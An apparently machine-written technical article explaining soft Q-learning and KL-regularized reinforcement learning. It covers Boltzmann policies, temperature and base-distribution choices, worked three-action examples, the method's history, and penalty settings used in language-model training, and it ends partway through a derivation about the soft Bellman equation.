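# Soft Q-learning and maximum-entropy policies: choosing actions by value while staying near a base distribution

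## What it means to weight a base distribution by value

Classical reinforcement learning methods estimate each action's value, meaning how much reward it will bring, and take the action with the highest estimate. Soft Q-learning instead draws an action at random from a reweighted base distribution. The base distribution gives each action a fixed probability. Soft Q-learning divides each action's estimated value by a temperature, takes the exponential, and multiplies the action's base probability by the result. It then divides the products by their sum so that they are probabilities again. Actions with high estimates become more likely than under the base distribution and actions with low estimates less likely, and the temperature controls the size of this shift.

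The base distribution can encode knowledge, such as the habits of a human driver or the sentences a pretrained language model tends to write. It can also encode none and give every action the same probability. This uniform case is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and much of the literature treats only that case. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) lists six motivations that have led researchers to it, including tractable control, exploration and robustness to noise, and all six lead to the same exponential formula.

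### States, actions and two ways to measure randomness

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state s, takes an action a, incurs a cost or collects a reward, and moves to a new state (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015, *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*). The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects them. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to every action in every state. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following the policy, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

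Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that always takes the same action has zero entropy. The uniform distribution over n actions has the largest possible entropy, log n, which is 1.099 nats for three actions.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the base distribution π0:

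KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/π0(a)]

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times likelier an action is under the policy than under the base. The divergence is the average log of that ratio over actions drawn from the policy. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is also asymmetric. Actions the policy never takes add nothing to the sum, however common they are under the base, but the divergence becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action the base never takes. A policy with finite divergence therefore can't take any action that has zero probability under the base.

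### The one-step problem and its solution

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, begin with a bandit, a problem with one state, one choice and one reward. The state can then drop out of the notation. The task is to find the policy that maximises expected value minus a charge for leaving the base:

J(π) = E[Q(a)] − τ KL(π‖π0), with a drawn from π

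The temperature τ is a price in units of reward per nat. Moving one nat away from the base is worthwhile only if it brings in more than τ of extra expected reward. The policy that strikes the balance is the Boltzmann policy:

π\*(a) = π0(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(b) exp(Q(b)/τ) over all actions b

The normalising constant Z turns out to carry most of the information. Its logarithm times the temperature, V = τ log Z, is the soft value of the state, and it allows a shorter way of writing the policy:

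π\*(a) = π0(a) exp((Q(a) − V)/τ)

To prove that this policy is the best one, Schulman and colleagues take an arbitrary policy π and compute its divergence from π\*. The logarithm of π\*(a) is log π0(a) + Q(a)/τ − V/τ. Putting that into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(π‖π\*) = KL(π‖π0) − E[Q(a)]/τ + V/τ

and multiplying by τ and moving the terms around gives

E[Q(a)] − τ KL(π‖π0) = V − τ KL(π‖π\*)

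The left side is the objective J(π). On the right, V does not depend on π, and the divergence term can only lower the total. J(π) is therefore largest when that divergence is zero, at π = π\*, and its maximum is V. The soft value V is thus the best score a policy can achieve after the penalty for diverging from the base distribution.

The identity proves that the Boltzmann policy π\* is optimal, and it also shows that any other policy falls short of the best score by exactly τ times its divergence from π\*. For example, if a neural network imitates π\* with a divergence of 0.1 nats at a temperature of 2, it loses exactly 0.2 units of penalised reward. This loss is measured in the objective defined by the Q-values, which may themselves be wrong.

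The same formula can be derived with calculus. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, adds a Lagrange multiplier for the condition that probabilities sum to one, then differentiates. The result is that, for each action, the log ratio of the policy's density to the base's must equal the reward over τ plus a constant. The objective is strictly concave, so the solution is unique. Fan also reads the result as a form of Bayes' rule, in which the base is the prior, exp(Q/τ) stands in for the likelihood and the policy is the posterior. This reading helps with intuition, but a reward is not evidence in the ordinary sense, and choosing a temperature means deciding how much evidence one unit of reward is worth.

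An action gains probability relative to the base exactly when its value exceeds the soft value V. For any two actions a and b, the ratio of their probabilities is their ratio under the base times exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/τ). A lead of 2.3τ in value therefore multiplies the odds by about ten, regardless of the other actions' values. Adding the same constant to every value leaves the policy unchanged, as does multiplying the values and the temperature by the same factor. Schulman and colleagues point out that one could rescale the rewards instead of using a temperature. A temperature therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. For example, 0.1 with rewards between 0 and 1 is the same setting as 10 with rewards between 0 and 100.

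Most problems have more than one step, and in these Q must be the soft Q-value, which is the expected reward after an action minus τ times all later divergence from the base. It excludes the current step's divergence because that depends on the policy's distribution over actions, not on which action was chosen. With soft Q-values, which can be computed recursively using the soft Bellman equation, the formula is optimal in every state. Putting ordinary Q-values into the same exponential gives a different policy. When the base is uniform, this older practice is called Boltzmann exploration. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) explains that it adds randomness at the current step but does not favor actions that lead to states where the policy can stay random later.

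### Three actions, worked through

In an example state with three actions, the base distribution gives the actions probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their values are 1, 2 and 3. The best action is very unlikely under the base distribution. The calculation for τ = 1 follows.

| Action | Base probability | Value Q | exp(Q/τ) | Product | Policy | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 2.718 | 1.903 | 0.448 | 0.64 |
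| 2 | 0.29 | 2 | 7.389 | 2.143 | 0.505 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 3 | 20.086 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 4.73 |

The products add up to 4.246, and the soft value is the natural logarithm of that sum, 1.446. Action 1 loses probability because its value is below the break-even point, while the other actions gain probability. Expected value rises from 1.310 under the base distribution to 1.599 under the policy. The policy's divergence from the base is 0.153 nats, and subtracting this from 1.599 gives the soft value, 1.446.

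Action 3's probability increases by the largest factor, but the Boltzmann policy still chooses it less than one time in twenty. Always taking action 3 earns 3, but its divergence from the base is log(1/0.01) = 4.605 nats, so its penalised score is −1.605. Always taking action 2 scores 0.762. Staying with the base scores 1.310, which beats both. The identity gives the same score for always taking action 3. That policy's divergence from the Boltzmann policy is log(1/0.0473) = 3.051 nats, and subtracting this from the Boltzmann policy's score of 1.446 gives −1.605.

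### Cold, hot and uniform

Changing only the temperature moves the policy along a path between the base and the greedy choice.

| Temperature | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Soft value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.678 | 0.310 | 0.012 | 1.322 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 1.446 | 0.153 |
| 0.5 | 0.207 | 0.632 | 0.161 | 1.610 | 0.689 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.540 | 4.591 |

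As τ goes to infinity, every exp(Q/τ) goes to 1, so the policy approaches the base and the soft value approaches the average value under the base, 1.310. As τ goes to 0, the odds of any inferior action against the best one shrink in proportion to exp(−gap/τ), where the gap is the difference in their values. The policy therefore becomes greedy, and the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum, 3. If several actions tie for the best, they share the probability in proportion to their base probabilities. The greedy choice is limited to actions with nonzero base probability, because multiplying a zero probability by exp(Q/τ) leaves it at zero.

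As the temperature falls, action 2 becomes more probable than action 1 at about 1.13, and action 3 becomes more probable than action 2 at about 0.30. Between those temperatures, the most probable action is neither the most probable one under the base distribution nor the best one, so the policy is not a linear blend of the two extremes. The KL divergence rises towards a limit of 4.605 nats, the negative log of the best action's base probability. Because the divergence is bounded, the total penalty τ KL still goes to zero as τ does.

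A uniform base removes the preference for familiar actions, and what remains of the penalty is a reward for randomness. With n actions, π0(a) = 1/n, and the divergence simplifies to

KL(π‖uniform) = log n − H(π)

When the base is uniform over n actions, maximising expected value minus τ KL is the same as maximising expected value plus τ times entropy, the maximum-entropy objective, because τ log n is a constant. In the example at τ = 1, a uniform base gives the three actions probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Action 3 had probability 0.047 under the earlier base, with the same values and temperature, so temperature alone does not determine how strongly a policy favours high-value actions.

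The constant τ log n can confuse readers who compare code or papers. Haarnoja and colleagues define the soft value with a plain integral of exp(Q/τ) over actions, while Schulman and colleagues average exp(Q/τ) under the base distribution. In the uniform version of the example, a plain sum gives 3.408 and the average gives 2.309. These differ by log 3, but the policies are identical. The value 3.408 is correct for the entropy objective, although it looks like a bug because it exceeds the value of the best action. It consists of an expected value of about 2.575 and an entropy bonus of about 0.832.

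### Where the formula came from

The formula appeared in control theory before it appeared in Q-learning. Steering a noisy system at the lowest expected cost means solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a nonlinear partial differential equation that quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of dimensions grows. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits Kappen with showing in 2005 that a certain class of these problems can be solved with path integrals, a technique from quantum mechanics. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2008) assumes that control acts linearly on the system, that its cost grows with its square, and that noise and control act in the same directions. A logarithmic change of variable then makes the equation linear. The lowest expected cost becomes −λ times the log of the average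 of exp(−cost/λ) over the paths the system would take without control. This is the soft value with its sign reversed, and the distribution of uncontrolled paths is the base. In Kappen's example, a spider walking home from a bar should cross a narrow bridge if it is sober but go around the lake if it is drunk, because its random swaying may well tip it into the water. The designer cannot choose λ freely in this setting, because the noise and the cost of control together determine it.

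Todorov's 2006 paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* takes a similar approach for a finite set of states. The controller chooses the transition probabilities directly, and the cost at each step is a state cost plus the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities. The best transition probability is the uncontrolled one times exp(−cost-to-go of the next state), up to normalisation, and finding the costs-to-go reduces to an eigenvector problem. The divergence has a fixed weight of one, so raising the state costs has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Todorov used this method to compute shortest paths on a grid. With a cost of 50 per step, the rounded answers matched the true path lengths. With a cost of 1, they were too long but almost perfectly proportional to the true lengths. Todorov also warned that a very large cost makes the exponential indistinguishable from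 zero on a computer. Programmers now avoid this by subtracting the largest exponent before exponentiating and adding it back after taking the logarithm.

These two lines of work soon converged. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) considers control problems whose entire cost is a KL divergence, so finding the best control becomes probabilistic inference. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues had arrived at exponential weights while working on the inverse problem, inferring a person's reward from demonstrations. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. As Dai and Du describe it, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning chooses the most random distribution over trajectories that still matches the expert's average features, and a trajectory's probability under that distribution grows exponentially with its total reward.

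Rubin, Shamir and Tishby used information theory to treat the policy as a channel of limited capacity, trading value against the information needed to choose an action. Fox and colleagues applied the penalty to learning from samples in an algorithm they named G-learning. They used it to counter the bias from taking the best of several noisy estimates, which favours overestimates, and weakened it as data accumulated. Most of these methods worked with tables or simple distributions such as Gaussians. Haarnoja and colleagues used neural networks for continuous actions, with the uniform base, and named their algorithm soft Q-learning. The general base has since become prominent again in language models, where developers penalise a model for drifting from its pretrained version while they train it on human preferences.

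### One temperature under many symbols

Each of these communities uses its own notation. Some put a weight on the divergence, which is the temperature, and others put a weight on the reward or cost, which is the inverse temperature. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014), for instance, follows Todorov but multiplies the state cost by a factor α, so a large α corresponds to a low temperature. Papers that use costs instead of rewards also put a minus sign in the exponent.

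| Work | Symbol | In terms of τ | Base | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | τ | τ | reference policy π̄ | rewards |
| Haarnoja and colleagues | α | τ | uniform | rewards |
| Fan | β | τ | reference policy πref | rewards |
| Dai and Du, fixed base | λ | τ | reference policy π0 | rewards |
| Dai and Du, moving base | η | 1/τ | policy of the previous iteration | rewards |
| Kappen | λ | τ | uncontrolled diffusion | costs |
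| Fox and colleagues | β | 1/τ | prior policy ρ | costs |
| *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* | α | 1/τ | uncontrolled dynamics | costs |
| Todorov | none | fixed at 1 | uncontrolled transition probabilities | costs |

Both α and β are used for the temperature in some work and for its inverse in other work. In Fan's notation β is the temperature, so a value of 0.1 lets the policy move far from the base distribution. Fox and colleagues use β for the inverse temperature, so the same value keeps the policy close to the base. Setting the parameter very high shows which convention a piece of code follows, because the policy collapses onto one action if the parameter is an inverse temperature and returns to the base if it is a temperature.

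## Choosing the base distribution and the temperature

The Boltzmann formula leaves the base distribution and the temperature to the designer. The two choices interact, because a base probability has the same effect as a handicap on an action's value:

π0(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) = exp((Q(a) + τ log π0(a))/τ)

The term τ log π0(a) is zero or negative, and its magnitude grows with the temperature τ. If one action has a tenth of another's base probability, its value must be 2.3τ higher for the policy to choose both equally often. That difference is 23 units of reward at a temperature of 10 and less than a quarter of a unit at 0.1.

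### Four kinds of base

| Base | What it assumes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The list of actions, or the unit of measurement, is a fair one | Duplicated or rescaled actions change the policy |
| Demonstrated behaviour | The demonstrators acted sensibly in the states the policy will visit | The fitted distribution is too narrow where data are scarce |
| Pretrained model | Good answers already have appreciable probability | Rare good answers are expensive to choose and hard to find |
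| Previous policy | The current policy is a sound place to start the next step | Nothing holds the policy near its starting point |

Fox and colleagues say the base should express everything the designer knows about the actions and nothing more, so it should be the highest-entropy distribution that fits this knowledge. If the designer knows nothing, that is the uniform distribution. Their example of partial knowledge is an agent that can walk into walls. Ordinary Q-learning can delete such moves if the designer knows they never help, but it can't use the weaker knowledge that they usually hurt. A base distribution can use it by giving those moves a lower probability. Fox and colleagues also warn that a wrong base slows learning.

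A base can also be learned from records of actions by people or an older controller. This is common in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and the penalty keeps it near actions that the data cover. Such a base is an imperfect copy of the demonstrator, and the fit can be worst where the policy needs guidance. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports that some bases learned this way disrupt training. This could easily happen with a Gaussian base whose spread is too narrow. If the policy has the same spread σ as the base but its mean is shifted by δ, the KL divergence between them is δ²/(2σ²) nats. For a shift of 0.5, that is 12.5 nats if σ is 0.1 and 1,250 nats if σ is 0.01, so a fit that is ten times too narrow makes the penalty a hundred times too large.

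Pretrained language models encode knowledge that is hard to write down as rules, such as which strings of symbols form a valid program. When the policy is a language model, an action can be a single token or a whole response. The base probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so even an ordinary response has a tiny probability if it is long.

The policy can never choose an action that the base gives zero probability. This is useful for ruling out illegal moves, but harmful when the zero is accidental, as when a designer estimates the base by counting actions in a dataset and a legal action never appears there. Language models normally give every token some probability, but developers who sample only from the most likely tokens set the rest to zero.

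Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy to seek reward and another to deal with punishment, and each serves as a base for the other. Early in training, these bases rest on poor value estimates and can concentrate on bad actions, which suppresses the alternatives. Wang and Uchibe therefore mix each base with the uniform distribution, with weight ε on the uniform part. For any finite number of actions n, each action then has a base probability of at least ε/n, so no policy can diverge from the base by more than log(n/ε) nats. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the limit is 3.7 nats.

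### Why a uniform base is not neutral

A uniform base distribution depends on how the designer lists the actions. In the three-action example with values 1, 2 and 3, a uniform base at τ = 1 gave the worst action a probability of 0.090. If the software lists that action twice, under two names, its total probability rises to 0.165 and the best action's falls from 0.665 to 0.610. The duplicate doubles the worst action's odds against each of the others, which has the same effect as raising its value by τ log 2. A greedy policy would not change. Dividing the action's original base probability between the two copies corrects the problem.

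The entropy bonus and the KL penalty from a uniform base differ by τ log n at each step, where n is the number of available actions, so they are equivalent only if n is the same in every state. In most board games it varies. A policy trained with the entropy bonus can collect up to 4.6τ per step in a position with 100 legal moves but at most 0.7τ in a position with two, so it will favour positions with more legal moves for reasons unrelated to winning. Under the KL penalty, the most it can collect for randomness is zero in both positions.

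Episodes of variable length cause a related problem, even when the number of actions is constant. At a temperature of 0.1 with ten actions, each extra step can earn an entropy bonus of up to 0.23, so the policy may delay finishing the task to collect it. The KL penalty never rewards delay, but it can favour ending an episode early when continuing would require heavily penalized departures from the base distribution.

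With continuous actions, entropy depends on the unit of measurement. Multiplying an action by c adds log c to its entropy, so a robot joint's angle has 4.05 more nats of entropy in degrees than in radians for the same behaviour. This constant does not affect the best policy if the temperature and the number of steps are fixed, but it does change the meaning of any entropy target.

Nonlinear rescaling changes the policy too. A base that is uniform over speeds between 0 and 1 gives speeds below 0.1 a probability of 10%. A base that is uniform over the square of the speed, which is proportional to kinetic energy, gives them 1%. Neither base is a better representation of having no knowledge. The KL divergence partly avoids this problem because converting both the policy and the base to new units doesn't change it, but the designer still has to specify the base.

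### When the base moves

A fixed base stays the same throughout training. The alternative is to penalise divergence from the policy of the previous iteration. If Q₁ is the value estimate in the first iteration, Q₂ the estimate in the second, and so on, each iteration performs the update

πₖ(a) ∝ πₖ₋₁(a) exp(Qₖ(a)/τ)

The symbol ∝ hides a normalising constant that is the same for every action in the state. Substituting the formula for πₖ₋₁, then the one for πₖ₋₂, and continuing back to the start gives

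πₖ(a) ∝ π0(a) exp((Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) + … + Qₖ(a))/τ)

The original base appears only once, while the sum of values gains a term with every step. If the value estimates stay about the same, the sum after k steps is kQ, so the policy is the one a fixed base would give at temperature τ/k. The original base therefore has less influence as the steps accumulate. An action whose value is higher by Δ at every step becomes more likely than one that was m times likelier under the base after about τ log(m)/Δ steps. For τ = 10, Δ = 1 and m = 10,000, this takes 93 steps.

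In the three-action example, with base probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, small updates add up when each starts from the previous policy. At a temperature of 10, one update raises the best action's probability only from 0.010 to 0.012, but ten raise it to 0.047 and a hundred to 0.999. No single update moves the policy more than 0.005 nats from the previous one, yet after a hundred updates it is 4.59 nats from the original base, close to the maximum of 4.61. Repeated updates can change any base probability except zero.

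With a fixed base, the temperature τ sets the penalty for departing from the base and so determines where the policy ends up, whereas with a moving base it determines how fast the policy changes. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) describes the update as adding Q/τ to the policy's log-probabilities, with 1/τ as the learning rate. It notes a qualitative similarity to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limit the change between successive policies by other means.

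Relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Peters and colleagues published in 2010, and dynamic policy programming both use moving bases. Dynamic policy programming penalises divergence from a baseline, then makes the new policy the next baseline. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) presents a version for neural networks, known as MPO. Each round starts at the current policy, where the divergence is zero, so MPO estimates ordinary Q-values rather than soft ones. It reweights sampled actions by exp(Q/τ), then trains the network to imitate the reweighted sample, with a second limit on divergence to prevent overfitting. REPS reweights states and actions together, whereas MPO takes states from stored experience and reweights only the actions. Because the network approximates each reweighted distribution, the formula with the sum describes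 MPO's policies only roughly.

With a moving base, errors in the individual estimates can average out in the sum, but over a long run the base does nothing to keep the policy near a trusted starting point.

A designer can have both by charging τ₀ per nat of divergence from the original base and τ₁ per nat of divergence from the previous policy. Setting c = τ₁/(τ₀ + τ₁), the update becomes

πₖ(a) ∝ π0(a)^(1−c) πₖ₋₁(a)^c exp(Qₖ(a)/(τ₀ + τ₁))

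Each update now brings back some of the original base distribution and reduces the previous policy's influence by raising it to the power c. If the values settle down, the policy converges to π0 exp(Q/τ₀), as it would with the fixed penalty alone. The penalty for moving away from the previous policy affects only how quickly the policy converges. Training a language model with PPO and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model approximates this method.

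### Ways to set the temperature

In a single choice, multiplying the values and the temperature by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged. Over many steps, multiplying every reward and the temperature by c also leaves it unchanged. At the last step, the Q-values are just rewards, so they and the soft value are multiplied by c. At each earlier step, the Q-values add a reward to the next step's soft value, so they are multiplied by c too. Because only the ratio of reward scale to temperature matters, code that divides rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation changes the effective temperature whenever the estimate changes.

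The simplest method is to pick a fixed temperature, usually by trial. Experiments by Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, show why trying several values is worthwhile. Their base is the action distribution of a planner, which simulates many action sequences in a learned model and favours those with high returns. With no penalty, their method reduces to an earlier one that only maximises estimated value, and with an infinite penalty, to another that only imitates the planner. On difficult simulated control tasks, the method learned faster and reached higher final performance with intermediate penalties than at either extreme, and it succeeded in some environments where both extremes failed.

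Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace the fixed price with a budget, because reward and divergence have no natural common scale. The designer chooses the permitted divergence ε in nats, averaged over states, and the algorithm finds the matching temperature by minimising

g(τ) = τε + average of τ log Σ π0(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

In MPO, π0 in this expression is the previous policy. The slope of g is ε minus the average divergence at that temperature, so the minimum lies where the average divergence equals ε. This temperature is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. In the three-action example, ε = 0.153 nats gives τ = 1 and ε = 0.689 nats gives τ = 0.5. Doubling the rewards doubles the temperature and leaves the policy unchanged.

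The budget is an average over states, so at a common temperature, states whose actions differ widely in value can account for much more of it than others. If the base moves, the budget limits the change in each iteration, not the total distance from the starting point.

A feedback controller can also adjust the temperature toward a target divergence, without solving an equation. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert describes the controller from the first work that trained such models on human preferences. The controller compares the measured divergence with the target, limits the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies the temperature by one plus a tenth of that error. Each update therefore changes the temperature by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

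Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate soft Q-values and another to draw actions, uses a target for entropy instead. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, introduced the target because the right temperature differs between tasks and also shifts during training, as a better policy collects larger rewards. They adjust the temperature by gradient descent on

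J(τ) = τ × (average entropy − target entropy)

The temperature falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. The constraint applies to entropy averaged over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) moves the constraint from individual steps to the whole trajectory.

Haarnoja and colleagues compared the automatic method with temperatures tuned separately for each simulated task, using five training runs per algorithm, and found that the automatic method worked well on every task. They also trained a four-legged robot to walk in about two hours. In the simulated tests, the policy took its mean action instead of sampling one, so the scores show that the method helps training but don't measure how well the random policy performs. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*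 (2026), automatic tuning has since become the usual practice, and the customary target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions.

How much randomness this target allows depends on the scale of the actions. For a one-dimensional action the target is −1 nat, which a Gaussian reaches with a standard deviation of about 0.09. That leaves a modest amount of randomness if actions range from −1 to 1, but makes the policy almost deterministic if they range from −100 to 100. With a finite set of actions, a target can also be impossible to reach. Three actions allow at most 1.099 nats of entropy, so with a target of 1.2 the temperature would rise forever.

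G-learning keeps the base distribution fixed and weakens the penalty for departing from it as data accumulate, setting τ = 1/(kt), where t is the number of updates and k is a constant. Fox and colleagues show that at each point some temperature makes the update unbiased, because averaging over the base distribution errs in one direction and choosing greedily errs in the other. Their argument does not identify that temperature. They choose k by running several short trials and keeping the value that gives the lowest cost. Setting the temperature proportional to the recent prediction error gave similar results.

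After t updates, the G-learning policy is proportional to π0 exp(ktQ). A moving base gives a policy of the same form when the values are constant, but it adds up all the estimates so far, while G-learning multiplies the latest estimate by t.

A second parameter, also called temperature, often appears in the same code. Wang and Uchibe use one to make their agent explore, raising the entire policy, including the base, to the power 1/T. A language model's sampling temperature works the same way. As T grows, the policy approaches the uniform distribution rather than the base, so raising the sampling temperature does not bring a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

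### What the penalty costs in reward

The penalty can reduce the reward by only a limited amount. Let a\* be the best action in each state without the penalty, and suppose that its base probability is at least p everywhere. The policy that always takes a\* earns the highest possible reward, and its divergence from the base in each state is log(1/π0(a\*)), which is at most log(1/p). With a discount factor γ, its total discounted penalty is at most τ log(1/p)/(1−γ). The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty scores at least as well on that objective, so its reward falls short of the highest possible by no more than this amount.

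The best penalised policy must score at least as well as this one on the penalised objective. Its reward before the penalty is at least as high as its penalised score, because the penalty is never negative. It follows that

lost reward ≤ τ log(1/p)/(1−γ)

For a uniform base over n actions, the loss is at most τ log(n)/(1−γ), a bound also given in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026). With ten actions, a temperature of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 2.3. This is small if rewards are at most 1 per step, since the discounted total can then reach 100.

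The bound is often loose. In the three-action example at τ = 1, the bound is 4.61, while the actual loss in expected value is 1.40. At τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.46 and the actual loss is 0.001. The bound counts the whole divergence penalty as lost reward, although the penalty is only a term in the objective. The loss also can't exceed the gap in expected reward between the base and the optimum, because the best penalised policy never earns less reward than the base. This second limit is sometimes tighter.

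A designer can use the bound to choose a τ that keeps the loss below some tolerance ε, but this choice affects how much data is needed. Liu studies a learner that can query a simulator for any state and action. When the target is the penalised optimum and ε is smaller than τ, the number of samples grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² without a penalty. Approximating the unpenalised optimum to within ε requires a temperature well below ε, which brings back the 1/ε² rate. The penalty therefore saves data only when staying near the base is part of the goal.

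### How the base model's coverage limits learning

The bound depends on the logarithm of the best action's base probability, so the best penalised policy may still choose an answer that is very unlikely under the base distribution. Suppose a language model gives the correct answer to a problem with probability one in a million, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A policy that always answers correctly has a divergence of 13.8 nats from the base model. The best penalised policy answers correctly only 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but 99.8% of the time at 0.05. The switch happens near 0.072, where the penalty for always answering correctly equals the reward. If there are many correct answers, the same calculation applies to their combined probability.

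The answer can be hard to find even when its reward outweighs the penalty for moving away from the base distribution. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies a learner that explores by sampling responses from a language model. It defines the coverage coefficient as the largest density ratio between the best penalised policy and the base. This is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base before a good one turns up by chance. In the example, it is about a million at τ = 0.05.

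Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm must draw a number of samples from the model at least on the order of this coefficient, up to a ceiling of exp(R/τ) for rewards between 0 and R. This holds even if the learner can sample from updated versions of the model as well as from the base. Poor coverage need not increase the number of rewards the learner has to observe. For an earlier method with a novelty bonus, that number doesn't depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to run the method efficiently. The distinction matters in practice because a reward may require a human judgement or a slow test, while a sample requires only computation.

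The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few reward queries and runs in time polynomial in the coverage coefficient. It uses additional samples from the base model to narrow the set of responses to test. The paper also shows that changing only the training objective can't give the same guarantee in polynomial time if the learner explores only with policies of the form being trained. Under further assumptions, exploring token by token replaces the coverage of whole responses with the coverage of single tokens, which is usually far better.

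These theorems concern a simplified model in which log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, as if a developer trained only the last layer of a network. Liu's sample counts, in contrast, do not depend on the base, even if it gives some actions almost no probability. The two results are compatible because Liu's learner can try any action directly, while a language model has too many possible responses to list, so the learner has to find the good ones by sampling.

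### How language-model developers set the penalty

Developers who trained models on human preferences at first adjusted the temperature to meet a divergence target. Lambert reports that they later switched to a small constant, and that the current version of open-instruct, an open-source training library, uses 0.05. Many recipes for reasoning models, which train on problems with checkable answers, dropped the penalty for diverging from the pretrained model. Lambert's explanation is that a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences, so the penalty is less necessary.

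Recipes from 2026 for models that use tools also omit the penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and his co-authors tested a small penalty in TMax, their recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set it to zero in the final version. This test is direct evidence only for terminal tasks. The other recipes show what developers chose, but they don't show how the same models would have turned out with a penalty.

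Even without the penalty, the model tends to stay fairly close to where it started. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal which found that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original model in KL divergence. In a run he shows of OLMo-2-7B trained without the penalty, the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept increasing. But this tendency of the training process doesn't provide a way to control where the policy ends up.

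Many of these recipes still restrict the policy relative to a base that changes during training. Tool-using agents take minutes to finish an episode, so the copies of the model that generate data lag behind the copy being trained. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, instability was absent below five turns of interaction and increased beyond ten. Several developers now discard the training signal from tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the generating and training copies.

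*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) builds the restriction into the objective by using the policy that generated each piece of data as the base for that data. The best policy for each update is again a Boltzmann policy, and the trainer doesn't need to keep a separate reference model in memory. The base stays a few checkpoints behind the model, so the pretrained model's influence weakens over many updates, as in the derivation for a moving base.

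## Learning the soft values

The designer chooses the base distribution and the temperature, but the values in the exponent must be learned. In a one-step problem, learning them means estimating each action's average reward. With more steps, an action's soft Q-value also depends on later rewards and penalties, which depend on a policy computed from the values. The soft Bellman equation resolves this circularity by relating the values in each state to the values in the states that can follow.

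### The soft Bellman equation

Let s′ be the next state and γ the discount factor. For a general base distribution π0, Schulman and colleagues give the equation as

Q(s,a) = E[r + γV(s′)], where V(s′) = τ log Σ π0(b|s′) exp(Q(s′,b)/τ)

The expectation is over the reward r and the next state s′, and the sum is over every action b available in s′. V(s′) is the best penalised score from s′ onwards, so it includes all the later penalties. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the largest Q-value in s′ instead of V(s′).

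If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, an iterative method solves the equation. It starts from any table of Q-values, computes the right-hand side for every state and action, replaces the old values with the results, and repeats. Each pass is called a backup.

To see why this works, suppose two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, differ by at most ε in any entry. Then each term exp(Q₁/τ) is at most exp(ε/τ) times the matching term for Q₂, and the same is true of their averages under the base. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by τ turns this factor into an added ε, so V₁ is at most V₂ + ε in every state. The same holds with the tables swapped, so the soft values differ by at most ε. The backup averages them over next states, which can't widen the gap, and multiplies them by γ. The new tables therefore differ by at most γε.

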